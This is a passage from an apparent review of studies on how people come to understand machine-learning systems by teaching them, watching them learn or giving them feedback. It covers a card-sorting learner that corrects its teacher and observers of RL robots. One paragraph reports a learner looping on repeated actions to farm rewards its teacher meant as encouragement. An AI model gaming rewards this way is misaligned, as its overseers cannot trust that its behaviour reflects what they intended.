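People who received feedback on their intentions taught better than people who received none. Their advantage over the middle group is much less certain, because the p-value is just under 0.05 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.10 in a two-sided one. All three groups rated their own understanding low and were very frustrated.

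Richter and colleagues treat better teaching as evidence of better understanding, but acknowledge that they found no improvement in people's explicit understanding. The teaching may have improved only because the feedback steered people away from methods that weren't working. Someone who means to teach "large" but shows small tokens and gets a bad score will try something else, without necessarily realising why the first attempt failed.

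After every fifth round, the robot filled in the puzzle using what it had learned so far. The researchers could have asked people to predict beforehand how it would do this, to find out whether the better teachers were also better at predicting the robot's behavior.

### A learner that corrects its teacher

In most of these studies, people receive information about the system and have to notice for themselves what they have misunderstood. The learner in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) instead estimates what its teacher believes it knows, and responds when that belief seems wrong.

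People taught the learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differed in colour, fill, number and shape, but only one of these mattered. Suppose red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. The teacher has put red diamonds in the first bin and blue ovals in the second. To the teacher, who knows the rule, these clearly show sorting by colour, but they fit sorting by shape equally well. Adding a red oval to the first bin and a blue diamond to the second would rule out shape, because both bins would then contain ovals and diamonds, and a rule lets only one shape go in either bin. A teacher who thinks the learner has already understood may just add another red diamond, which fits both rules.

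The learner normally made one statement about what it knew or was unsure of. When it detected a likely false belief in the teacher, it added a correction, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", followed by an alternative it hadn't ruled out. Callaghan and colleagues compared this learner with two that had no model of the teacher's beliefs. One made two ordinary statements whenever the first learner would have made a correction, and the other did so at random times. Thirty people taught all three.

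People's next card gave the learner significantly more information about the rule after a correction than after two ordinary statements from either of the other learners. People also found this learner's feedback more useful, but their confidence that they had understood what the learner knew did not rise significantly. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught better but "aren't necessarily aware it's happening".

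The study didn't ask people to predict the learner's answers, but they could end the session whenever they thought the learner knew the rule, and they earned an extra dollar if they stopped as soon as it did. Someone with a sound mental model of the learner would stop neither too early nor too late, so when people stopped gives some idea of how well they understood it. Corrections did not significantly reduce the number of unnecessary cards after the learner had found the rule. With corrections, people tried to stop too early somewhat less often, but this difference wasn't reliable either. The corrections clearly improved the next card, but any effect on people's knowledge of the learner was too small for this study to detect.

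The task was simple, and many participants found the three learners hard to tell apart. With a harder rule, people might have had more false beliefs to correct. But if a learner is good at prompting its teacher for useful examples, the teacher could have less need to understand it.

### Watching a system learn

If advisers learn by seeing how the system responds, someone who only watches might learn just as much. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people conclude when they watch a robot learn but can't intervene. They interviewed nine people and then gave a questionnaire to 34 others.

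The 34 participants watched simulated robots on two tasks. In one, a robot cleaned a room while avoiding furniture. In the other, a robot arm pushed a box of medicine across a table. For each task, they saw clips from the beginning, middle and end of training. They estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and described its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

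Participants received a short introduction to learning from rewards and a description of what each robot earned rewards for. Their estimates of the robots' progress followed the actual progress, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and that the arm overtook it later. So people can see roughly how well a robot is doing without teaching it themselves.

Hilpert and colleagues did not score the other answers for accuracy, but some were clearly wrong or went beyond the evidence. In the interviews, one person thought a robot crossing a frozen lake wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards didn't include safety. Another thought it had memorised which squares to avoid. The robot stored a number for each move from each square and raised or lowered it according to what happened next. "Memorised" is a reasonable description, but someone who imagines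 human memory may expect the robot to recognise the same danger in a new room, which it couldn't do.

Similar beliefs can lead to bad advice. Hilpert and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used rewards to communicate with a learner, much as they might praise a child for a good start. The learner only collected the rewards, so it could get into a loop of repeating the same actions to earn more. A teacher who only watched for good behaviour might not notice that the learner was not using the rewards as the teacher intended.

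### Advisers compared with users

No published experiment seems to have given the same test of understanding to people who advised a system and people who only used it. The nearest comparison covers only how accurate people thought the system was. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which people reviewed three rounds of images and estimated the system's accuracy after each. Those who gave feedback made lower estimates than those who didn't (p < 0.01), after allowing for the system's actual accuracy in each round.

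Giving feedback may have made people pay more attention to mistakes. A lower estimate of a system could therefore mean that they had corrected an overly favourable impression, or that they were underrating a good system.

People's beliefs about what happens to their feedback could also matter. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes experiments that varied whether people were told the system was learning from them but kept its accuracy constant. The main measures were again perceived accuracy and trust. This design can isolate the effect of believing that advice works, but people can't learn how a system responds to correction from one that doesn't respond.

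A direct comparison would need a system that really changes. One person could advise it, and a second could watch a recording of the session, including every correction and its effects. A third could use the system as it changed, without seeing the corrections. All three would then predict the finished system's outputs on new cases, without seeing its explanations, and what one further correction would change.

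If the adviser and the watcher did equally well, the benefit would come from seeing the corrections and their effects. If the adviser did better, choosing the corrections would probably have helped too. The researchers would also have to ask everyone how they would decide each test case themselves, because the corrections would have moved the system toward the adviser's opinions. The most informative cases would be loans that the adviser would approve but the finished system still refuses.
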